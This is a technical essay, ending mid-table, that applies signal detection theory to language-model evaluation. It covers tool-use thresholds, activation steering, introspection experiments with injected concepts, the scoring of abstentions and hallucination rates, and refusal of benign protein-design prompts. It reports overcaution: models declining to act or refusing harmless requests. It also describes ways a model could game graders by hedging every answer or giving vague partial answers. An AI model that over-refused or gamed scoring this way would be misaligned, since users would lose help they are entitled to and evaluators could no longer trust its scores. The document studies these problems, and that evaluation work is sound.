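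P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the amount of evidence at which the fitted curve reaches 50%, and a positive value means that the model endorses acting too rarely. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have almost the same slope, 0.57 and 0.58, but criteria of +2.36 and +0.14. Their fitted chances of saying "Yes" are 45% and 75% at ΔU = +2, and 8% and 22% at ΔU = −2. Qwen3-14B scores 62% on the whole set and Qwen3-32B scores 69%, though they distinguish good actions from bad ones about equally well.

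The study covered 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Among the models that answered without reasoning first, the criterion was well estimated for 21, and 18 of those were conservative. Size does not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B with the same number of parameters had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. These two releases err in opposite directions, as gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini did on When2Call.

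Sensitivity behaved more like an ability. It generally rose with model size within a family. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Across 18 models, it correlated with d' on three of four other benchmarks about when to act, at 0.67 to 0.70.

The curve is only an approximation, as the median answers of the 21 models show:

| Evidence ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
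|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The models distinguished helpful actions from harmful ones but took little account of how helpful or harmful they were. They also accepted actions that slightly overshot the goal, such as an ice bath for someone slightly hot, about as often as helpful ones. Nine of the 21 models did not reach 50% at any level of evidence, so their τ values are extrapolated. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the sign of τ and on the ranking of models. Because τ closely follows c divided by d', low sensitivity also makes a model's bias look more extreme.

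"Conservative" here means more cautious than the rule. Dong and colleagues did not give the questions to people, and the rule ignores side effects, so some of the models' extra caution may be reasonable.

### Reluctance to act and preference for "No"

Half the FLIPACT questions warrant acting, so an unbiased model would say "Yes" about half the time in both the original and reversed wordings. Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B and three Gemma models said "Yes" to 19–36% of the original questions and 75–90% of the reversed ones, which shows a reluctance to act. GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models said "Yes" to 15–20% of the original questions and, with one exception, to 9–26% of the reversed ones. Low rates in both wordings show a preference for the word "No".

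Separating the threshold for acting from the word preference changes how these models compare:

| Model | Criterion, original wording | Threshold for acting | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

GLM-4-32B is slightly too ready to use tools, but with the original wording alone it looks as reluctant as Qwen3-14B and more reluctant than phi-4. An evaluator who encouraged it to use tools more would worsen its overuse.

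Rewording the question without reversing it does not reveal this. When Dong and colleagues replaced "wise" with "appropriate" or four other phrasings, at least 15 of the 16 models still looked conservative, because "No" still meant not using the tool. They also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability and writes no text, so it cannot favor an answer word. Its criterion was +1.35, so in at least one model a conservative criterion arose without a word preference.

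### Moving the threshold inside the model

A prompt may fail to move a threshold, so Dong and colleagues also shifted thresholds directly, using activation steering. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal state that distinguished its "Yes" answers from its "No" answers on FLIPACT, then added that pattern while the model worked on When2Call. All five models in the main test moved toward calling the tool. The largest shift was in Mistral-Small-24B, whose call rate rose from 37% to 55% and whose c fell from +0.39 to −0.13.

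The method is unreliable. In a wider set of 16 models, steering moved 11 significantly toward acting, but only four passed all the controls, which included a comparison with random patterns of the same size. Steering can also reduce sensitivity (d'). Mistral's threshold (c) ended closer to zero than it began, which should have raised its accuracy slightly, but accuracy fell by three points. The researchers had allowed d' to change by up to a quarter when they chose the steering strength.

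They then made the shift permanent in four models by training each one to imitate its own steered answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers to FLIPACT questions. On questions held back from training, the results were:

| Model | Sensitivity a | Criterion τ | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 to 0.55 | +2.33 to −2.11 | 60% to 64% | 78% |
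| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 to 0.73 | +1.88 to +0.86 | 65% to 70% | 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 to 0.35 | +2.17 to +0.30 | 59% to 61% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 to 0.42 | +3.47 to +0.19 | 59% to 62% | 79% |

The imitation training produced no statistically significant changes in sensitivity. The data were precise enough to rule out a change larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but not for the other two models, so Mistral may have lost some sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and accuracy much more on FLIPACT, but gave no consistent improvement on other benchmarks.

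After the imitation training, c moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that the researchers could score. AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it. The ordinary formula for d' would have been misleading on QuestBench, which tests whether models can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve. For Qwen3-8B, d' appeared to rise by 0.72 while AUC fell slightly. The two evidence distributions had different spreads, so d' changed simply because the criterion moved along the curve.

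Accuracy rose by one to six points in all ten combinations where the model started out conservative, and fell in 12 of the 13 where it started out too ready to act. With equal spreads and equal numbers of each kind of trial, accuracy is highest at c = 0, so a shift toward acting helps a model that starts above zero, unless the shift overshoots, and hurts one that starts below. Accuracy fell most, by almost ten points, for Mistral on When2Tool, where the model judges whether a task needs a tool. Mistral was already answering "Yes" on nearly every task that needed one, so the shift added only false alarms.

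An evaluator who wants to correct a threshold therefore needs to know whether it is above or below zero. On five benchmarks, Dong and colleagues steered five models toward acting, and balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs. It fell in one pair when they used 50 labelled examples to decide whether to steer, in which direction, and how strongly. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked about as well as steering and is much simpler.

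Much of the effect of the imitation training was on the preference for "Yes". Qwen3-8B endorsed acting 30 percentage points more often than before on the original wording, but 11 points less often on the reversed wordings, where "Yes" means leaving the tool alone. The shift in c was also far smaller on When2Call, where the answers are letters (0.04 to 0.07), than on QuestBench, where they are "Yes" and "No" (0.55 to 1.97). On When2Call and a benchmark with free-form replies, a control trained only to favour "Yes" moved c less than the steered version did, so a small effect beyond the word preference did carry over.

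### Whether the criterion is a stable trait

Within FLIPACT, a model's criterion is very consistent. When Dong and colleagues split the situations into two halves and compared the criteria from each, the reliability was 0.97. Models that accepted more harmful actions also accepted more overshoots. Rewording the question without reversing it mostly preserved the models' ranking.

Models' criteria are mostly inconsistent across benchmarks. Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3.5-9B have nearly the same criterion on FLIPACT, +2.91 and +2.88, but on When2Call their criteria are +0.76 and −0.52, so the first calls tools too rarely and the second too often. Across 18 models, the correlation with the FLIPACT criterion was about zero for When2Call and QuestBench, 0.19 for When2Tool, and 0.51 for BFCL, a test of function calling. The BFCL correlation fell to 0.21 without the three models that had the lowest FLIPACT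 criteria. The results are sensitive to which models are included. Adding two models with lower sensitivity changed the When2Call correlation from −0.01 to −0.46.

Dong and colleagues leave the cause open. The sample is small and its criteria fall within a narrow range, so any correlation would be hard to detect. The answer format probably matters too. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's apparent caution on FLIPACT is a preference for "No", which can't affect a When2Call answer given as a letter. The number of options also changes the result. On When2Call, JEV's c was −1.15 when it had to judge whether calling a tool was right, but +0.02 when it could also ask the user a question or decline. The change occurred because JEV asked a question in many of the cases where it had wrongly favoured the tool.

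Turning on reasoning also lowered Qwen3.5-27B's criterion from +2.67 to +1.57, without significantly changing its sensitivity. The criterion is best treated as a property of a model with a particular prompt, answer format and reasoning setting. Evaluators should measure it on the task they are interested in, and cannot use a value from one benchmark to correct the score on another.

### Detecting concepts injected into the model

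A model's threshold and sensitivity are hard to separate when it almost never gives the response being tested. Experiments on whether models can detect changes to their own internal states have this problem. Researchers record a model's internal pattern for a concept such as "bread", add that pattern while the model is working on something else, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Trials with an injection are signal trials, and those without one are noise trials.

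Lindsey (2026) ran the original experiment on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the same behaviour in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped injecting them before asking the question.

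| Study | Model and condition | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, base model | 40–42% | 42.3% |
| | Gemma 3 27B, post-trained | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| | The same, with refusal weakened | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| | The same, after a document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% |

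Ranking these models by hit rate alone would be misleading. The Gemma base model reports an injection about four times as often as the post-trained model, but it does so just as often when nothing was injected, so it has no sensitivity.

The result for Claude Opus 4.1 is evidence that the model has real sensitivity to injections, but the measurement is imprecise. Lindsey counted a hit only when the model named the right concept, a stricter standard than the one for false alarms. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With a hit rate of 20%, d' is about 1.0 if the false alarm rate is 3% and about 1.7 if it is 0.5%. In both cases c for reporting an injection is high (above 1.3), so a "no" is weak evidence that the model registered nothing.

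These estimates assume equal spreads, which is doubtful here because some concepts are much easier to detect than others. Gemma noticed "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. A forced-choice task would avoid the problem. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Godet in which a model located injections better than chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer.

Later work suggests that the standard question elicits only part of the ability. When the researchers weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0.0% to 7.3%. After the change, d' was 1.8, but it's unclear whether it had risen, because a measured rate of 0.0% is too imprecise to establish the original false-alarm rate. If the true rate was about 0.1%, d' was already 1.8 and the increase in hits came entirely from a lower threshold. If it was 1%, d' rose from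 1.1. Distinguishing between these cases would require thousands of control trials.

A small trained adjustment to the same model gave clearer evidence. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the training examples, with no false alarms. Those examples showed the model when to report an injection, so they may have taught it part of the skill. The researchers argue that the adjustment mostly amplified an existing process, because the model remained sensitive to injections at much the same points in the network as before.

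A high threshold does not explain the Qwen model's poor performance on the plain question. Its hit and false-alarm rates on that question give a d' of only 0.13, so lowering the threshold until false alarms reached 0.8% would have raised hits to only about 1%. After the model read a document explaining how introspection might work, hits averaged 39.9%, for a d' of about 2.2. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of the injection in the middle of the network that faded in the last few layers. The document seems to have changed how much of that information reached the answer.

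No single prompt works best for every model. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Qwen reached its highest accuracy, 84%, with a vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text.

An injection might also make a model say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, injection raised the score for "Yes" by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or something unrelated, so the apparent detection was only a bias toward "Yes". Lindsey found no such increase on unrelated questions in Claude Opus 4.1. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) also found none in models that process both images and text, and these models gave false alarms in 0.3% of 972 trials without an injection.

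Control questions should include some that the model is unsure about, because a moderate push toward "yes" will not show when the model is almost certain that the answer is "no". In the Qwen model, injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they changed it by up to 26 points. Under several prompts, the change on these questions was larger than on the question about injection.

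Researchers must also decide how to count garbled replies, which strong injections often produce. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) excludes them when it calculates detection rates. If half the replies are garbled and the model reports an injection in 40% of the rest, it has detected 20% of all injections. Researchers should therefore report the share of excluded replies alongside the hit and false-alarm rates.

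## Scoring "I don't know" and hedged answers

A test that accepts "I don't know" has to give that reply a score, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Developers train and select models for high scores, so a model's threshold for answering may come to match the scoring rule. How often the model abstains then partly reflects that rule.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs L points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score from giving it is

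p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). An evaluator who wants the break-even point to fall at a chosen confidence t should therefore set the penalty at

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The 2025 paper from OpenAI mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 0.67. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so plain accuracy rewards guessing.

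*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses another form of the same rule, with 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. This form sets the same threshold but shrinks the differences between scores. At t = 0.75, a gap of 0.10 between two models on the penalty scale becomes 0.025.

The rule is also a special case of the formula for the best criterion, β. A correct answer (a hit) scores 1, a wrong answer (a false alarm) scores −L, and abstaining scores 0, so β = L × P(wrong) / P(right). Answering when the evidence exceeds β is the same as answering when the probability of being correct exceeds t.

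### Reject options and exam penalties

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a pattern they cannot identify reliably. The best policy is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Raising the threshold leads to fewer errors but more rejections.

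Some exams for people work the same way. Until 2016, the SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That penalty sets t at 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. Guessing became worthwhile once a student could rule out one option. The American Mathematics Competitions give 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. This sets t at 0.25, so a blind guess among five options loses points on average compared with leaving the question blank.

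People respond to such penalties differently. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT subject tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty. With a small penalty and a reminder that the questions came from the SAT, women skipped more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well. Test-takers who skipped questions scored lower than others with the same knowledge. Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found the same pattern in Chile's university entrance exam. When the exam dropped its penalty for errors, the gender gap in skipped questions shrank by 70%. Scores on tests that penalize errors therefore reflect willingness to guess as well as knowledge.

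### Why accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI's 2025 paper uses the break-even rule to explain why language models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Training on text leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, especially of facts that appear only once, such as an obscure person's birthday. Later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". This shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of the guessing that incentive causes.

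Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four models from late 2025, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. These are the Kalai and colleagues results when the prompt did not mention scoring:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 1 with safeguard |
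|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy but improves their scores when scoring deducts a point for each error, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 left about 33% of the questions unanswered, and the other three models left 1% to 7%. When the rubric included an instruction never to abstain, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the others' hardly changed. At least some of Claude's apparent ignorance was therefore reluctance to guess. An open rubric also made GPT-5-mini, which had left about half the questions unanswered,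 more accurate than o4-mini.

To measure competence, an evaluator can tell the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and ask for its best guess. Adding a penalty tests a different skill, choosing the right questions to answer.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, and risk is the share that are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bold model that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The break-even rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

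| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.95 | 72 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.9 | 64 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.8 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 | 0 |

The models swap places at a penalty of about 8.4. In general, the average score per question is

coverage × (selective accuracy − t) / (1 − t)

so a model scores above zero only if its selective accuracy exceeds t. At a penalty of 9, the bold model's selective accuracy is exactly t, and it does no better than a model that never answers.

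The bold model might do just as well as the cautious one if it answered fewer questions, so the swap doesn't show that the cautious model is better at deciding when to abstain. To find out, the evaluator ranks the bold model's answers by confidence, keeps only the most confident ones, and plots the risk at each level of coverage as a risk–coverage curve. Suppose the bold model's risk is 4% at 50% coverage and 10% at 80%. At 50% coverage, it would give 48 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, which is worth 30 points at a penalty of 9. The next 30 answers include 6 errors and cancel those 30 points. The bold model scored zero because its threshold was too low for the penalty. At equal coverage, it has the same risk as the cautious model.

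The area under the risk–coverage curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower values are better. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, the curve is flat at the model's overall error rate. The area shrinks when a model knows more and when its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, so it should not be used to measure second-order sensitivity. A model with one fixed abstention policy has only one point on the plot, so Zhang and colleagues compare it with other models at the same coverage.

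### What the AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" measures

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a widely cited test of factual knowledge that allows abstention. The original set, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, but it states no numerical penalty. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

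If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four classes, the main score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This is the break-even rule with a penalty of 1, so answering pays above 50% confidence. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. The hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This is easy to misread. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures add up to 142%, which is impossible under that definition. Under the correct one, the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

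In a November 2026 post, the company gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at its highest reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current version, lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures show a large difference in willingness to guess. They don't show which model would know more if it had to answer everything, because the rate treats every abstention alike. Two invented models with identical results on 100 questions show what it leaves out:

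| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / declined | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 20% |
| Declined questions it would have got right | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy if made to answer | 55% | 80% |
| Hit rate for answering | 91% | 63% |
| False-alarm rate for answering | 22% | 50% |
| d' | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Model B knows much more than Model A but is far worse at telling which of its answers are right. The published measures show neither difference. If we set partial answers aside, the hallucination rate is the lowest possible value of the false-alarm rate, and the two are equal only if the model never declines a question it would have got right. We can later calculate limits on how many of the declined questions the model would have got right, but we can find the actual number only by forcing it to answer them.

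The same uncertainty affects the top of the leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, and its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Claude leads if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about half a point, and otherwise Gemini leads. Gemini would match Claude's accuracy if it could correctly answer about a quarter of the questions it didn't fully answer.

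A change in the rate is more informative when accuracy is also known. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy did not fall. Raising the threshold alone would normally have lowered accuracy, because the model would have withheld some correct answers too, so the newer model probably also has more knowledge or is better at recognising its errors.

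Artificial Analysis also combines the two measures in its overall index of model ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. These weights set a threshold of their own, at

p = 1 / [2(1 − accuracy) + 1 − hallucination rate]

For a model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate near zero, an extra answer raises the index only if it is more than 56% likely to be correct. If the hallucination rate is 50%, the answer must be more than 77% likely to be correct. The threshold that maximises the index therefore differs between models, and the prompt contains none of this information.

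### Whether models use their confidence and follow a threshold

A model's abstentions might depend on its confidence even if they don't change with a stated penalty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), using 1,000 SimpleQA questions that they rewrote as multiple choice. They first made the models choose one of four answers and recorded the probability of each choice. They then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

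GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. It abstained more often when its earlier answer had a low probability, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

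The abstentions were still poorly chosen. Selective accuracy was 69.1%, only slightly higher than accuracy when the model answered everything. The recorded probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90. At that AUC, keeping only the most confident 43% of answers should have given a selective accuracy of about 94%, assuming normal distributions with equal variance for right and wrong answers.

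To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's internal states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model responded to new ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Over the same range, selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions the model answered) fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

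Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in the rule for using it. This split is questionable because they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The pattern they added may therefore include a preference for or against the abstention option, and if it does, part of the "confidence" effect is a shift in threshold. The experiment does show that something inside the model controls abstention and that researchers can change it.

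The models followed instructed thresholds only loosely. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose. However, when its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%, so it was much more cautious than the instruction required. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's later compliance partly reflects that selection.

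The small open models that Moon tested barely responded to the stated threshold, and some of their decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Across five thresholds, the 12 models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the instruction produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A prompt that permitted abstention without stating a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

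Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into a chance of being right. Moon released the answer only if that chance exceeded t. This policy answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with selective accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. But the conversion has to suit the questions being asked. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and applied it to questions about less popular subjects, the policy answered too often and scored lower than a policy of never answering at t = 0.75.

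### Whether training improves the decision to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain. A typical method, TruthRL, rewards correct answers with 1 point, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. Models trained this way make fewer errors, but they might do so by answering better or by choosing more wisely when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing each model with its untrained version. If r₀ is the original error rate, the risk at coverage c is

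r(c) = r₀ / c − G_ans − [(1 − c) / c] × G_dis

G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training and abstains on 30 after training. If 25 of those 30 were among the original errors and training corrects 3 more, 12 errors remain among 70 answers, a risk of 17%.

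Zhang and colleagues applied this to three open models and three sets of factual questions. For comparison, they used the original models without further training and withheld answers based on a separate measure of confidence. When that measure was the probability of the answer's words, G_dis averaged 59.5%, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. With semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, the average was 84.6%. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good external filter at choosing when to abstain. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%.

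This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and adding the filter afterwards. With a probe as the filter, this approach averaged 1.5 percentage points less risk than TruthRL at equal coverage, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It also keeps coverage adjustable, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how often the model answered.

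Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reached a compatible result with Qwen3-14B. They trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were correct, and compared it with a filter based on the original model's judgment of its answers. On TriviaQA, replacing the filter with the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The answers were the same, so these gains came only from better choices about which to release. Four versions of reinforcement learning on the answering model gave no consistent gains, but each used only 504 questions, so a larger training run might succeed.

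On new material from Natural Questions, the selector outperformed the filter but still scored lower than it would have by never answering, so its benefit depended on how closely the test questions resembled its training questions.

Training a model to recognise the limits of its ability can also damage that ability. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Models trained on bare labels retained on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while those trained with reinforcement learning retained nearly all of it. A model can also attempt about the right share of problems but misjudge which ones it can solve. One model chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its decisions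 were wrong. After such training, an evaluator should measure forced-answer accuracy again, because it may have changed.

### Grading hedges, lists and partial answers

All of these measures assume that a grader can tell an answer from an abstention. A reply such as "It may have been 1912, but I'm not certain" could count as either. Suppose that a model gives 50 plain correct answers, 20 plain wrong ones and 30 hedged ones, of which 12 are right. The evaluator's treatment of the hedges changes every result:

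| Treatment of hedged answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score at penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade them as answers | 100% | 62% | 24 |
| Count them as abstentions | 70% | 71% | 30 |
| Credit the right ones and excuse the wrong ones | 82% | 76% | 42 |

The last treatment is the one to avoid because it gives credit for correct hedged answers without penalizing wrong ones, so a model's best strategy is to hedge everything. The grading instructions for SimpleQA prevent this by ignoring the hedge. A hedged answer counts as correct if it contains the full correct answer and nothing that contradicts it, and a wrong answer counts as wrong even if it is hedged. This is a sensible default because a user may act on a suggested answer whether or not it is hedged.

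If the model states a probability, the evaluator can give credit for the uncertainty itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. If q is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

This reward is closely related to the break-even rule. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds a threshold t, and scores 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error, which is the penalty rule on another scale. Averaging its score over every t from 0 to 1 gives half of this reward, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold. A model that is right with probability p does best by stating p. Its expected reward is then p², which increases as the model becomes more accurate.

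Other ways of rewarding confidence can have side effects. A reward based only on the Brier score would give full marks for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed reward combinations lowered accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions.

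Graders also need a rule for replies that list several answers. If the grader accepts any list containing the right answer, a model that gives one candidate a 40% chance and another 30% can raise its chance of credit from 40% to 70% by naming both. A consistent alternative is to score the list as if the model had picked one item at random. If the penalty for a wrong answer is L, a list of two that contains the right answer scores (1 − L) / 2, which is 0.5 when L is 0, 0 when L is 1, and −1 when L is 3. Under this rule, a list never has a higher expected score than its most probable item alone.

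Answers are often only partially correct because they are imprecise. One AA-Omniscience question requires the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and Jackson and colleagues classify "25" as partially correct. A partial answer adds nothing to the main score and lowers the hallucination rate as much as an abstention would, so a model can avoid being marked wrong by giving vague answers. Stating the required precision in the question, as this benchmark does, at least makes the standard clear. Evaluators should also report partial answers as a separate class.

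OpenAI acknowledges that "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every reasonable reply, since a model may also leave out a detail it is unsure of or ask what the user meant. A clarifying question can count as an abstention when the original question is clear, but it may be the best response when the question is ambiguous, so ambiguous questions need a separate score. Refusals because of potential harm also need their own category.

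The coding of abstentions needs checking, regardless of who or what grades the replies. Moon compared two language models and a simple rule with human-checked labels on 240 replies. The rule looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence and otherwise matched the answer against a list. The models agreed with the labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of replies, and the rule on 83.8%. Much of the difference came from replies that gave no real answer but had no explicit abstention. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were like this, so the rule missed almost all of them. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, changing only how abstentions were coded shifted the average score by 0.27 points per question. Moon recommends stating which coding an evaluation uses and repeating important comparisons with a second, human-checked coding.

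## Measuring how readily a model refuses

When an evaluator treats refusal as a detection task, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. A low or negative criterion (c) means the model refuses readily.

A test that contains only harmful requests can't show whether a model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or only more cautious. Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests before an update and 98% after it. If its refusal rate on harmless requests stayed at 16%, its d' rose from 2 to 3. If that rate rose from 16% to 50%, d' is still 2 and the model has only become more cautious.

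Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, show how large the difference can be. They gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set repeats one task with a different target: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). The models also received 15 explicitly harmful prompts. Eight models refused at least 95% of the explicitly harmful prompts, but those same eight refused anywhere from 3% to 91.5% of the benign ones. The table shows six of them, with d' and c calculated from the dual-use and benign prompts:

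| Model | Explicitly harmful refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | d' | c for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 2.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.8 | +1.3 |
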